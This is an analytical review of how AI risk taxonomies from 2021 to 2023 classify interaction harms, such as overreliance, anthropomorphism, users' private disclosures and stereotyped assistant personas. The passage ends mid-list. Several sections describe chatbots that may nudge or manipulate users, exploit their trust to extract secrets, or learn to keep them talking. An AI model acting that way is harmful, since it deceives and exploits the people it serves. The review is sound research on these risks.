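# Human-computer interaction harms in language model risk taxonomies

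## What is an interaction harm, and why did risk taxonomies need a category for it?

Human-computer interaction harms, or interaction harms for short, arise from how a person perceives, trusts or responds to a computer system while using it. With chatbots such as ChatGPT, people typically treat the machine as human, rely on it more than its competence warrants, or tell it things they would otherwise keep to themselves. Since 2021, several taxonomies of language model risks have included a separate category for these harms, alongside older categories such as discrimination, privacy and misinformation.

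A harm taxonomy is a published scheme that sorts the possible harms of a technology into named categories. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote two. The second, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), has three stated purposes: to help researchers discuss risks and ways to reduce them, to make the subject easier for the public to follow, and to support decisions inside the organisations that do the research.

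How a taxonomy categorizes a harm affects who is asked to fix it. The first DeepMind taxonomy, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), traces risks to the points where they arise. For example, the people who assemble the training data can redact private information that a model might leak, and product designers can change a voice assistant that comes across as a submissive woman. The paper warns that origin is only a partial guide, since a fix further downstream is sometimes easier. Its overview of origins has no entry for interaction harms, although its abstract attributes them partly to training objectives and partly to product design. If a case of misplaced trust is filed under misinformation instead, it goes to whoever works on the model's accuracy, but users can still trust a more accurate model more than they should.

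Testing also depends on these categories, but having a category does not guarantee that a test exists. Weidinger and colleagues conceded in 2021 that benchmarks existed for only some of their risk areas. They wrote that there was little research on people using powerful conversational systems, partly because few specialists in human-computer interaction could get access to one. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) describes taxonomies as good for mapping harms but too broad for judging a particular product. Its example is false information, which may be a high risk when a user asks about politics and a low one in creative writing. That objection is fair, and it applies more strongly to interaction harms because they depend on the user as well as the use.

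### The basic terms

A language model is a system trained to predict text, which people can also use to generate it. In formal terms it represents a probability distribution over sequences of words or word pieces. For a sequence *w* of *T* pieces, the usual decomposition is

p(w) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

where each factor is the probability that the model assigns to the next piece, given all the pieces before it. Training adjusts the model so that the text in its training data receives a high probability. Software then produces new text by drawing from the distribution, one piece after another. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word does a small version of the same thing. The formula has no term for the reader, which is one reason why a study of the model by itself leaves interaction harms out.

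A conversational agent, commonly called a chatbot, is an application that uses a language model to converse with a user. One example is a bank's chat window where a customer reports a lost card and a language model writes the replies.

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as empathy or a stable identity, to a system. Apologising to a voice assistant for interrupting it is a mild example. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, which classifies 21 concerns about anthropomorphism, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from anthropomorphic design, the deliberate use of human-like cues such as names, voices and emotional language. The distinction matters for blame because companies choose the cues, while users do the attributing. Weidinger and colleagues (2021) wrote that people who see intent and agency in a chatbot may hold it, rather than its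 developers, responsible for what it produces.

Overreliance is depending on a system more than its competence warrants. A traveller who books a flight based on a chatbot's account of the visa rules, without checking with the embassy, is overrelying on it. Automation bias is deferring too much to an automated system's output, as when a driver follows the satnav past a no-entry sign. The two overlap a good deal, but in these examples the driver discounts contrary evidence in front of her, while the traveller never looked for any.

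### Why the output alone does not reveal the harm

When a runner asks a chatbot whether to take a rest day, the answer "You know your own body best" can be harmless. The same answer could harm a woman who has talked to the chatbot every evening for two months, thinks of it as a friend who understands her illness, and asks whether she should stop taking her tablets. No filter for toxic or illegal content would flag it in either conversation.

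*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains why the usual safety tests miss interaction harms. Most tests look at one prompt and one reply, but a pattern of behaviour can pass every such test and still do damage through repetition. Some behaviour also appears only after several turns. The paper cites work in which a model's expressions of selfhood, emotion or relationship appeared disproportionately later in the conversation. Standard sets of prompts are also written as if all users were alike, although people differ in expertise and state of mind, and models adapt their replies to the person they seem to be addressing. The deepest problem is measuring the effect on users. A classifier can detect manipulative language in a reply, but finding out whether that language changed anyone's decision requires studying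 the user.

They still see a use for output tests. Once experiments with people have tied a model behaviour to an effect, testers can look for that behaviour in the output as a proxy for the effect. This can help screen for a known interaction harm, but it cannot establish that the harm exists.

Their definition is narrower than the one above because it covers only harms that develop through repeated interaction, such as inappropriate attachment, social manipulation and overreliance. That seems too narrow, since a single misunderstood reply can cause harm, as the 2018 case described below shows.

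The same difficulty affected the scope of DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy. Weidinger and colleagues confined it to "raw" language models and set aside risks that depend on a specific application. They made one exception, for general conversational agents, in the section on human-computer interaction. Without that exception, the taxonomy would have excluded interaction harms, because people do not form relationships with a raw model.

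### From ELIZA to 2021

People had noticed the underlying tendency long before. Between 1964 and 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, which IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes as the first program designed explicitly for interaction with humans. He wanted a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, according to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), and did not set out to make a chatbot, a word that dates only from the 1990s.

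The program scanned a typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence using a rule attached to that keyword, and put part of it into a stock reply. For "It seems that you hate me", a rule could match "you" and "me", keep whatever words came between them, and return "What makes you think I hate you".

Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist because patients assume that a therapist's questions have a purpose. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient does not suppose that the therapist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum (1966) observed in *ELIZA* that speakers protect their sense of being understood by crediting the other party with background knowledge, insight and reasoning ability, and he called these "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". Researchers now speak of the ELIZA effect when users read more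 understanding or empathy into a program than its workings justify. In a story that writers on chatbots still repeat, Weizenbaum's secretary was outraged to learn that he could read the logs of everyone's conversations with the program. The anecdote is about one person, but it illustrates the worry about private disclosure that DeepMind's researchers included in a taxonomy some 55 years later.

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass extended the point from one program to computers in general. In *The Media Equation* (1996), they reported that people apply social rules such as politeness to computers even though they know they are dealing with machines. The 2021 DeepMind taxonomy relies on a later study by Kim and Sundar (2012), who called this effect "mindless" anthropomorphism. As Weidinger and colleagues summarise it, users give more social responses to a more human-like chatbot even though they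 know it is not human, and they tend to find its information more credible. A notice that says "you are talking to a machine" may therefore not prevent these responses, because they do not depend on a false belief that the chatbot is human.

Language models changed the quality of the text people were responding to. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued that readers interpret any text by building a partial picture of whoever produced it, including what that person knows and intends. A language model has no intention to communicate, they argued, so readers themselves supply the coherence they find in its output. They warned that this habit, combined with fluent text, makes automation bias more likely, and that such text enters conversations with no person or organisation accountable for its truth. In one of their examples, Israeli police arrested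 a Palestinian man after machine translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. They added that longer and more fluent passages could erase the cues that might alert a reader to such an error.

The claim that language models have no access to meaning is open to dispute, and the models of 2021 were far weaker than today's. Freire and colleagues discuss one reply from the philosophers Cappelen and Dever, who hold that the impression of talking to someone quickly disappears with ELIZA but persists with a large language model. Freire and colleagues answer that accuracy can decline over long conversations and that better performance might simply strengthen the ELIZA effect. A more capable system deserves more trust, but users can still trust it too much, so interaction harms can occur however the dispute is resolved.

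The last of these forerunners dealt with conversational systems directly. In July 2021 Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, reviewed the safety of chatbots trained end to end on dialogue data and named three effects:

- the instigator effect, in which the system itself generates harmful content
- the yea-sayer effect, in which it responds inappropriately to harmful content from the user, for example by agreeing
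- the impostor effect, in which the user receives inappropriate expert advice in a safety-critical situation, such as a medical question, an emergency or talk of self-harm.

Dinan and colleagues use the third name for a system that fills the role of an expert without being one. The name is easy to misread as describing a machine that passes itself off as human.

One example comes from a 2018 study of voice assistants by Bickmore and colleagues. A participant told Apple's Siri that they were taking OxyContin, an opioid, for back pain, and asked how many drinks they could have that night. Siri replied that it had set an alarm for 10 p.m. The participant concluded that it was safe to drink until ten and not after, and the researchers recorded death as the potential harm. Siri had given no medical advice, and its reply would pass any inspection of content, because the danger came entirely from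 how the participant interpreted it.

Dinan and colleagues argued that the yea-sayer and impostor effects are specific to conversational systems, because a bland reply such as "I agree with you!" becomes unsafe only because of what came before it. They also criticized how developers evaluated these systems. Developers often scored them on how human-like or engaging they were, and none of the methods the review covers accounted for real-world effects such as safety. If anything, developers were rewarding the qualities that lead people to trust a system.

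But the review said little about trust itself. Dinan and colleagues gave one short paragraph to openness about a system's non-human status and to the human-like relationships users form with it, and treated both as outside their scope. They returned to companionship when discussing conflicts of values, and raised the possibility of unhealthy reliance on a bot. So in mid-2021, a safety review devoted to chatbots had a category for bad advice but none for misplaced trust or attachment. DeepMind's first taxonomy, which cites the review, added a category for these harms.

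### The taxonomies in order of date

- 2021: Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, with human-computer interaction harms as the fifth of six risk areas.
- June 2022: Weidinger and colleagues again, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, the conference paper.
- October 2022, revised in 2023: a review by Renee Shelby and colleagues of sociotechnical harms, those that a technical system produces together with its social setting.
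- October 2023: a DeepMind framework for evaluating the sociotechnical safety of generative AI.
- April 2024: the draft generative AI profile of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a companion to its general framework for managing AI risk.
- July 2024: the final NIST profile, in which the nearest category is "human-AI configuration".

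## How did DeepMind's taxonomies of 2021 and 2022 define these harms?

DeepMind's two taxonomies treat interaction harms as a risk of conversing with a system that runs on a language model. The same 23 researchers wrote both papers. They worked on the first from autumn 2020 to summer 2021 and published it in December 2021. The second is a much shorter conference paper from June 2022. Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2021 that most existing chatbots and voice assistants did not use language models, and thought that adding language models might greatly expand what these tools could do.

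### How the authors drew up the list

Weidinger and colleagues described their method most clearly in 2022. They first held horizon-scanning workshops, in which DeepMind researchers from several disciplines listed harms they had seen in work with language models and others they thought might occur. They then reviewed the literature to understand each risk better and to look for gaps, drawing on computer science, gender studies, philosophy and political science, as well as policy papers, civil society reports and news articles. Finally, they grouped the risks by theme into six areas.

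Workshops like these are good at identifying possible harms but weaker at predicting how the public will behave, which interaction harms depend on. AI researchers can guess how a teenager or a hurried nurse will treat a chatbot, but neither method involved asking such people. The authors named interviews and case studies as methods that later researchers could add.

Both abstracts give a total of 21 risks. The headings match that total in the 2021 paper, but there are only 20 in the 2022 paper. The later paper reduces three risks about private and sensitive information to two, includes the risk of unethical advice under another risk, and adds one risk to the human-computer interaction area.

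### Why conversation has its own area

The other five areas are discrimination, information hazards (harm from revealing private or sensitive facts), misinformation, malicious use, and environmental and economic harms. Discrimination, information hazards and misinformation mostly come from what a model predicts, as when it repeats a phone number from its training data. Malicious use comes from a person's intentions. Weidinger and colleagues attributed interaction harms to applications that "directly engage a user via the mode of conversation".

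Interaction harms are not always easy to distinguish from harms in the other areas. If a company's own chatbot leads customers to reveal more than they meant to, that counts as an interaction harm, but a similar conversation counts as malicious use if a fraudster is using the language model to coax bank details out of a victim.

The interaction area includes overreliance only as a result of anthropomorphism, so some misplaced trust also falls outside it. In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues warned that as models improve at some tasks, users may start to believe their false statements on other tasks, but classified this as a misinformation harm. An accountant, for example, may stop checking a tool because its last fifty answers were right, without thinking of the tool as a person.

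The two versions divide the area as follows.

| Risk | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism leads to overreliance or unsafe use | Anticipated | Anticipated |
| Exploiting users' trust to obtain private information | Anticipated, combined with nudging and manipulation | Anticipated, as a separate risk |
| Nudging, deception or manipulation of users | Part of the risk above | Anticipated, as a separate risk |
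| Stereotypes from an implied gender or ethnic identity | Observed | Observed |

### From human-like language to unsafe use

In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues traced overreliance to chatbots' human-like language. People normally converse with other people, so a user who notices that a chatbot writes like a human may infer that it has other human traits, such as a coherent identity over time, empathy, the ability to take another's perspective, and rational reasoning. These inferences lead the user to overestimate what the chatbot can do, trust it too much, and rely on it where that is unsafe.

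Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to help his sister, who has a drinking problem. It answers warmly and thoughtfully, and he assumes it has considered what he told it last week. If the chatbot keeps no record of earlier conversations, its advice is based on much less information than he thinks, and he can make this mistake even if everything in the reply is true.

DeepMind's researchers described several ways in which such confidence could cause harm. A user may turn to a chatbot for a serious need it cannot meet, such as psychotherapy, and a sample dialogue shows a chatbot claiming a therapist's qualification. A user may be disappointed, which the researchers counted as a psychological harm. Or a user may give up effective control by trusting the chatbot "blindly", and act on a false answer that proper oversight would have caught. This last case involves both misinformation, because the answer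 is false, and an interaction harm, because the user did not check it.

The step from seeing human-like traits in a chatbot to relying on it unsafely is the most open to doubt, because someone can find a chatbot sympathetic and still not trust it with a tax return. The taxonomy cited studies in which people attributed more traits, and more credibility, to more human-like systems, but no case of a user being harmed as a result. It labelled the risk "anticipated", which seems right on that evidence.

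In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues kept the same argument but cut most of the detail. They still used identity and empathy as examples, but dropped perspective-taking, reasoning, disappointment and the loss of control. Psychotherapy now appears only in the statement of scope, which lists psychotherapy chatbots as an example of the specific applications the paper excludes.

### The accountability shift

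DeepMind's researchers used the term "accountability shift" for the tendency to blame a human-like chatbot instead of its developers. It draws attention away from the developers and makes it harder to hold them to account. For example, if a bank's chatbot gives a customer the wrong deadline and she loses money, she may complain that the bot lied to her, when the more useful complaint is that the bank deployed it without testing it.

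Weidinger and colleagues discussed the shift of blame to the chatbot under overreliance in both 2021 and 2022, rather than as a separate risk. It should be a separate risk, because it can occur without overreliance. A person who completely distrusts a chatbot can still blame it for insulting him. The people harmed by the shift may also include some who never used the chatbot, such as the target of a false rumour it produced.

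"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" (2021) offers thin evidence for "agency washing", a shift in blame from the organisations that train language models to the software itself. It refers to work by Rubel, Pham and Castro (2019) on algorithmic decision systems, a related technology. The shift is in whom people blame, not in who is legally liable. Blame still matters because the 2021 and 2022 taxonomies both assign much of the responsibility for reducing risks to the organisations that train the models, and those organisations will feel less pressure if the public directs its complaints at the software.

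### Disclosure and nudging

In conversation, people reveal thoughts, opinions and emotions that a company could hardly obtain in other ways. Weidinger and colleagues imagined a user who asks a chatbot what to cook for dinner. The chatbot replies that it depends on the user's mood and asks how they are feeling. The question is friendly and might lead to a better suggestion, but it also invites the user to put their emotional state on record, which a recipe search would not.

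The authors gave two reasons why users might tell a chatbot so much. Users who see it as human-like may trust it as they would trust a person, while users who are well aware that it is a machine may open up because they do not fear its judgement. On the second reason, the authors quoted Alison Darcy, the founder of the mental health company Woebot, who said that removing the human also removes the stigma.

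The two explanations have different implications for reducing the risk. Google's People + AI Research group, whose guidebook Weidinger and colleagues cited, recommends telling users clearly what a conversational system is and what its limits are. Such a notice should help users who half forget that they are typing to a machine, but it may encourage others to disclose things they are ashamed of, such as their debts. Weidinger and colleagues had combined the two explanations by their 2022 taxonomy, in which they wrote that people may share intimate details more openly when a system seems human-like and they also know that it is artificial.

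The damage usually comes after the disclosure, when someone uses the information for surveillance or to build an addictive application. The phrase "exploiting user trust" could refer to exploitation by the company that runs the chatbot, an advertiser who buys its data, or a government that demands its logs, and each would call for a different safeguard.

A chatbot can also steer the conversation by nudging. The authors quoted Thaler and Sunstein's definition of nudging, which is arranging choices so that people's behaviour changes predictably, without forbidding any option or significantly altering their economic incentives. A canteen nudges people when it puts fruit at eye level. A chatbot might do it by raising one theme before another or framing a debate in a particular way, and could lead people towards topics that reveal more about them. The authors considered nudging a hazard where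 users cannot see it, where nobody intended it, or where it leads to harm.

The 2021 report defines this risk inconsistently. The overview table, the list at the start of the section and the appendix all describe it as exploiting trust "to obtain private information". The table of contents and the heading of the discussion call it "exploiting user trust, nudging or manipulation". The text supports both titles, describing nudging first as a way to extract information and then as a way to influence what people believe and do. These harms are different, because a chatbot could persuade a pensioner to choose a worse investment without learning anything about her.

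Weidinger and colleagues therefore improved the taxonomy in 2022 by separating manipulation from privacy. The privacy risk kept the material on disclosure. The new risk covers nudging, deception and manipulation, starting from the concern that a conversational agent might learn to trigger people's well-known cognitive biases in pursuit of an objective. The 2022 paper also moved the point about "mindless" anthropomorphism from the discussion of overreliance to this new risk, where it suggests that knowing what a system is may not protect a user from being manipulated by it.

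### The comparison with recommender systems

In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues also compared chatbots with recommender systems, the software that decides which video or game a platform suggests next. They thought the comparison fitted best where developers optimise a chatbot's replies for the metrics these platforms use. Research on recommenders had identified polarisation and reduced well-being as risks, and one study found that video recommenders induced excessive use. If chatbots had similar effects, they wrote, users might find that their time was not well spent.

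The analogy is stronger for excessive use than for polarisation. A footnote elsewhere in the report notes counterexamples to the finding that recommenders lead people to increasingly extreme views. Excessive use needs only a system that developers reward for holding attention, which a chatbot can be as easily as a video feed. A chatbot may even hold attention better, since it writes each reply for one person instead of choosing from a catalogue.

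The 2022 paper omits the comparison. It keeps only a remark that private information could make recommendations of addictive applications more effective, which concerns other products. The later taxonomy therefore has no obvious category for someone whose only problem is spending five hours a day talking to a chatbot.

### Stereotypes in the persona

The last risk concerns the character a company gives its chatbot. In a 2021 example, an assistant called Jannine answers Jack's request for a dinner reservation by saying that his wish is her command. The problem does not depend on Jack trusting Jannine too much or telling her anything private.

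A company gives the assistant a gender or ethnicity, openly or by implication. The assistant then repeatedly performs a subordinate role for many users, which over time presents that role as naturally belonging to the group. Weidinger and colleagues called the result representational harm, which means stereotyping, misrepresenting or demeaning people, as opposed to denying them resources such as a job or a loan.

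An assistant can imply a gender through its name, such as Alexa, or by describing itself as female when a user asks. Its vocabulary, dialect and general knowledge can suggest an ethnicity. In one cited case, users could choose between virtual assistants called Jake, Darnell and Antonio, whom the designers presented as White, Black and Hispanic.

The evidence on gender comes mainly from voice assistants. A 2019 study by Hwang and colleagues found that all five assistants it examined in South Korea had female voices, described themselves as beautiful, and suggested intimacy and subordination. In a report that year, UNESCO also raised concerns that assistants model tolerance of sexual harassment and verbal abuse, and that a female voice makes women the "face" of errors that result from hardware and software designed mostly by men.

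A flattering ethnic stereotype can still do harm. Cave and Dihal (2020) found that AI systems that do not use language typically present as White, and as intelligent, professional or powerful. This portrayal harms people who are not White, because it reinforces an old racist association between intelligence and whiteness.

The taxonomies also cover stereotypes in their discrimination area, where a model picks up demeaning associations from its training data and repeats them. In the human-computer interaction area, the association can instead come from a name or voice that a product team chose, even if every sentence the model writes is unobjectionable. DeepMind allowed for some overlap in 2021, when it applied the instigator and yea-sayer effects described by Dinan and colleagues to stereotypes.

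Still, this risk fits awkwardly with the others. "Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" (2021) summed up the area as harms from users "overly trusting the language model, or treating it as human-like". Only the second half applies to a stereotyped persona, since a voice can reinforce stereotypes about women only if it sounds like a woman's. The harm also falls largely on people outside the conversation. Jack gets his table, but he and other users may come to expect women to behave like Jannine.

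### What "observed" and "anticipated" meant

Weidinger and colleagues labelled only the stereotype risk in this area as observed, in both the 2021 and 2022 versions. In 2021 they used the same sentence to describe every observed risk as a well-documented problem that needed a mitigation strategy. They said anticipated risks needed further analysis to show how likely they were and in what circumstances they would matter. The 2022 definitions were stricter. Researchers had already found evidence of observed risks in language models, while anticipated risks had not yet appeared but were likely enough to deserve attention.

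The stereotype risk does not clearly meet the stricter definition. Its evidence comes from voice assistants and other AI systems, and the authors themselves say that most dialogue tools at the time did not use language models. The evidence on disclosure was similar, since it came from experiments with earlier chatbots, yet disclosure remained an anticipated risk. One possible defence of treating the two risks differently is that anyone could hear the submissive female voice in a product already on sale, whereas the disclosure studies showed only that people revealed more, not that anyone had misused what they revealed.

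The 2022 paper adds to the confusion with an appendix table that lists evidence of each risk in large-scale language models. For interaction harms, the evidence includes a 2007 study of virtual women in online customer service, which appeared more than a decade before GPT-3. It also includes two sources on the exploitation of users, a risk that the main text still classes as anticipated.

Labels in other areas did change. The risk of cheaper disinformation went from "anticipated" in 2021 to "observed" in 2022, although both versions cite the same fake blog, which a student wrote with GPT-3. The labels therefore reflect the authors' judgement as well as the evidence. They also do not distinguish between a risk that has occurred once and one that occurs every day. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) draws on a taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues to measure how often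 different harms appear in real-world incidents.

The 2022 taxonomy discusses evidence and mitigation in detail for the risks it labels "observed" and outlines those it labels "anticipated" more briefly. As a result, the stereotype risk moved from last place to first and has its own passage on mitigation, while overreliance, privacy and manipulation have no such passage.

### The proposed remedies

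In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues proposed two measures for this area as a whole: careful product design, and penalising or filtering certain kinds of output, such as references to "self". They did not explain how the filtering would work. In general, a developer can penalise an output during training, so that the model becomes less likely to produce it, or block it afterwards with a separate filter. Either method could stop a chatbot from saying that it felt lonely over the weekend, which would remove one reason for users to believe it has feelings.

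A filter of this kind would probably be crude, because it would also catch harmless sentences such as "I can't find that booking." More importantly, the paper's explanation of anthropomorphism begins with natural language, which would remain after every "I" was removed. A chatbot that never used the first person might seem less like a friend, but it could still sound like an expert.

To avoid stereotypes, they suggested non-gendered voices or many different voices. Variety helps because it breaks the link between one group and the role of assistant. But it is not enough by itself, because a design team can offer several identities and still turn each into a stereotype, as the choice between Jake, Darnell and Antonio shows.

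The summary table in the appendix lists only two mitigations for this area, inclusive product design and non-gendered or multiple voices. Both address the stereotype risk, and the table lists none for overreliance or manipulation.

Besides advising clarity about what a system is, "Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" (2021) argues that better methods for explaining how a model reaches its output could help, because opacity may lead users to overestimate what a model can do. It also warns that fixing one risk can make another worse. For example, methods for reducing toxic language had biased models against marginalised groups. The notice that reassures an ashamed user may be a similar case.

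### Where the authors placed the cause

The remedies are uneven partly because Weidinger and colleagues never settled on a cause. In the 2021 abstract, they wrote of "presenting the system as 'human-like'", which is something a company does. In the overview table, they attributed the same harm to users "misjudging or mistakenly trusting the model", which makes it the user's error.

The abstract also names training objectives, but the paper says little about how these would produce the harms. The comparison with recommender systems suggests one explanation, since a chatbot rewarded for holding users' attention may learn to keep them talking. An appendix hints at another when it explains that developers can optimise a language model for dialogue by having it predict the utterances "most appropriate to maintain a conversation". That may mean only that the replies should make sense, but a model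 that learns to keep a conversation going could also learn to discourage users from ending it.

In the 2022 paper's summary table, interaction harms occur when a powerful conversational agent leaves people "deceived or made vulnerable" through direct interaction. In this wording, users are no longer at fault for trusting too much, but there is also no mention of the company that built the agent. The abstract does not give a cause for these harms.

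Product design is the most useful place to look for a cause. Telling users to be more careful has limited effect, but a company can change its chatbot's name, its voice, what it claims about itself and the measure it is optimised for. Describing the harm as users' mistaken trust risks shifting accountability again, this time from the developer to the user.

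## How do reviews of sociotechnical harm classify the same problems?

DeepMind's 2021 and 2022 taxonomies grouped interaction harms by the situation in which they arise, a conversation between a person and a machine. Later reviews mostly grouped harms by what people lose, such as privacy or control over their own decisions. If a chatbot talks a customer into an unsuitable loan, these reviews classify the harm as a loss of autonomy and treat the conversation as a detail of how it happened.

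*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest of the reviews, covering algorithmic systems of every kind, from search engines to self-driving cars. It defines harms as the adverse experiences people have as a result of a system's operation in the world. This definition should suit interaction harms well because it starts from people rather than the model.

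### Five types of harm from 172 works

Shelby and colleagues conducted a scoping review, which maps the research on a subject and covers a wider range of topics and study designs than a systematic review. They began in February 2022 by searching the ACM Guide to Computing Literature, which gave them 85 articles after they removed duplicates. They found another 125 sources by following citations and searching the publications of campaign groups and professional bodies. After excluding 38 items, they had 172.

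Two researchers separately recorded the harms described in each source. The team gave each new kind of harm a new code, or label, and stopped looking for sources when further reading produced no new themes. They then grouped the codes by reflexive thematic analysis, a method in which researchers revisit the material repeatedly and accept that their own standpoint affects their interpretation. Some terms were easy to merge, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury". Where several terms overlapped, the team usually kept the one most common in the literature.

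They ended up with five types:

- Representational harms reinforce unjust beliefs about social groups, as when an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns a disproportionate number of pictures of Black women.
- Allocative harms occur when a system withholds information, opportunities or resources from historically marginalised groups, for instance in housing or employment.
- Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works less well for some groups. One study of speech recognition found a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers.
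- Interpersonal harms occur when technology damages relations between people or communities. The four subtypes are loss of agency or control, technology-facilitated violence, diminished health and well-being, and privacy violations.
- Societal harms are large-scale effects on such things as public knowledge, politics and the environment.

The team adopted the first three names from machine learning research, where they were already standard. It developed the other two types during the analysis, and they cover much more. The interpersonal type includes 66 of the original codes, compared with 14 for representational harms, 11 for allocative harms and 10 for quality of service. Most interaction harms would belong in the interpersonal type, whose four subtypes also cover stalking, data leaks and car crashes.

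### Where trust and anthropomorphism would fall

The body of the review does not mention anthropomorphism, misplaced trust in a system, or systems that give a false impression of what they are. Shelby and colleagues knew of DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy, because they quote it on other harms. They also cite a scoping review of trust in human-AI interaction, but only as a precedent for their method.

The search probably explains part of this gap. Its eight terms included "algorithmic harm", "data harm", "allocative harm" and "representational harm", but none concerned conversation, trust or attachment. Following citations could have turned up work on these subjects, but papers on unfair allocation are more likely to cite other papers on discrimination than studies of people who confide in chatbots. The date also matters, because the team finished recording harms in July 2022, four months before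 OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The review's categories can still cover the effects of misplaced trust. When a chatbot steers a user towards a decision, the user loses some agency, although the review's own examples of this concern profiling and recommender systems, which may draw people towards harmful identities such as those built around disordered eating. When someone grows attached to a chatbot and is distressed because the company withdraws it, that is a loss of well-being. This subtype includes emotional manipulation, for which the review cites a design fiction, an imagined product that researchers use to provoke discussion. So in 2022 the support for this harm was partly hypothetical, both in the review and in DeepMind's taxonomies.

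Privacy fits these problems less well. Under privacy, Shelby and colleagues include unwanted flows of information, the feeling of being watched, collection without informed consent, and inferences that go beyond what users openly disclose. A woman who tells a friendly chatbot about her miscarriage has disclosed it openly, and she may also have accepted the terms of service. Under this definition, the company might violate her privacy only when it uses the information in a way she did not expect. The review quotes a person who kept seeing adverts for maternity clothes after a miscarriage and had no way to tell the app to stop. Chatbots pose nearly the opposite problem, because users can so easily tell them about a miscarriage.

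The word "interpersonal" is also an awkward fit for harms from chatbots, since a user and a chatbot are not two people. Under the definition, however, such harms need not come from direct contact between people, and they can include a diminished sense of self and agency. A man who stops seeing his friends because he prefers talking to a chatbot clearly fits, because his relations with other people have suffered. A man who trusts what a chatbot tells him about his medication fits only loosely, through the clause about agency, since he may feel entirely in control.

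The review does improve on DeepMind's taxonomy by placing digital assistants that reflect beliefs about women's submissiveness under stereotyping. DeepMind grouped stereotyped personas with problems of trust, where they fit awkwardly.

### Harms that need a user

In *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) began by asking what an evaluator can examine before anyone has decided what a system is for. Thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government took part in two workshops to draw up and test the categories. Another 30 researchers joined at a later conference session, and literature reviews over the following year added detail.

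The framework has two parts. The first covers the base system, meaning a model and its components without any particular application, and has seven categories: bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance, privacy and data protection, financial costs, environmental costs, and the labour of the people who prepare data and moderate content. The second covers people and society and has five categories: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment.

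A base system in this sense has no users, so the first part can capture at most the model behaviors that contribute to an interaction harm. An evaluator can test whether a model repeats a phone number from its training data, but not whether people will give it theirs. Overreliance and manipulation fit most naturally under "trustworthiness and autonomy" in the second part, although problems with trustworthiness and autonomy can occur separately. An untrustworthy chatbot may leave its users' autonomy intact if everyone knows it is unreliable, and a highly reliable one could still make people less willing to make up their own minds.

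Solaiman and colleagues focused on active, measurable, harmful impacts that researchers have documented or can trace directly to current and emerging methods. This bases the framework on evidence, but it also makes gradual interaction harms harder to include, because a person's confidence in her own judgement can decline for a long time before anyone can measure it.

### From a harm area to a layer of testing

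DeepMind changed its approach in October 2023. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) combined earlier taxonomies, including the one from 2021, into six harm areas. These were not presented as a new taxonomy in its own right, since their main purpose was to count which risks had tests. Five of the areas resemble those of 2021. The sixth, "human autonomy and integrity", replaces human-computer interaction harms and covers AI systems that compromise human agency or get around meaningful human control.

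The new area contains four risks. "Persuasion and manipulation" means exploiting users' trust, or nudging or coercing them into actions against their will. "Overreliance" means making people emotionally or materially dependent on a model. The other two are the use of someone's likeness without consent, as in a deepfake video, and the use of people's work or data without consent or fair payment, as when a company trains an image generator on an artist's pictures.

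Deepfake victims and artists, who may never have used the system that harmed them, share a category with chatbot users because all of them have lost some control over something that is theirs. This grouping is a reasonable description of what is at stake, but it is little help to whoever has to fix the problem, because licensing training data does nothing for a user who has become dependent on a chatbot.

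The meaning of overreliance also changed. In 2021 and 2022, it meant that users trusted a chatbot beyond its competence. In 2023, it meant dependence, and the example was skill atrophy, such as a decline in critical thinking from excessive use. The newer definition covers a translator who can no longer work without a chatbot, even if its translations are excellent, whereas the older one did not. It no longer covers a tourist who asks a chatbot once which mushrooms are safe to eat and believes the answer, though his case might count as misinformation.

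The definition of manipulation also has a weakness in the phrase "against their will". Nudging works by influencing what people want to do, so it seldom makes them act against their will in any obvious sense. A user who wants the premium subscription after weeks of friendly hints would probably say that he chose it freely. Read strictly, the phrase would exclude many of the cases that the 2022 taxonomy's discussion of cognitive biases was meant to cover.

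The 2023 taxonomy largely omits the risk of users disclosing private information, which DeepMind had listed as a separate risk a year earlier. Its privacy risk covers systems that leak, generate or correctly infer personal information, but not users who volunteer their own secrets in conversation. If a chatbot exploited a user's trust to elicit those secrets, this could count as manipulation, but that category covers actions in general and its example is self-harm.

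Anthropomorphism no longer appears in the name of any harm. Weidinger and colleagues mention it as something that can cause overtrust, in a passage on experiments with users. This is clearer than the 2021 and 2022 heading, which combined a cause with its effect, because people who think a chatbot has a personality have not necessarily been harmed.

The larger change is in the framework for testing, which has three layers:

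- Capability evaluation examines the system and its components, for example by checking how often a model states something false.
- Human interaction evaluation examines what happens to people who use the system, for example whether they believe the false statement.
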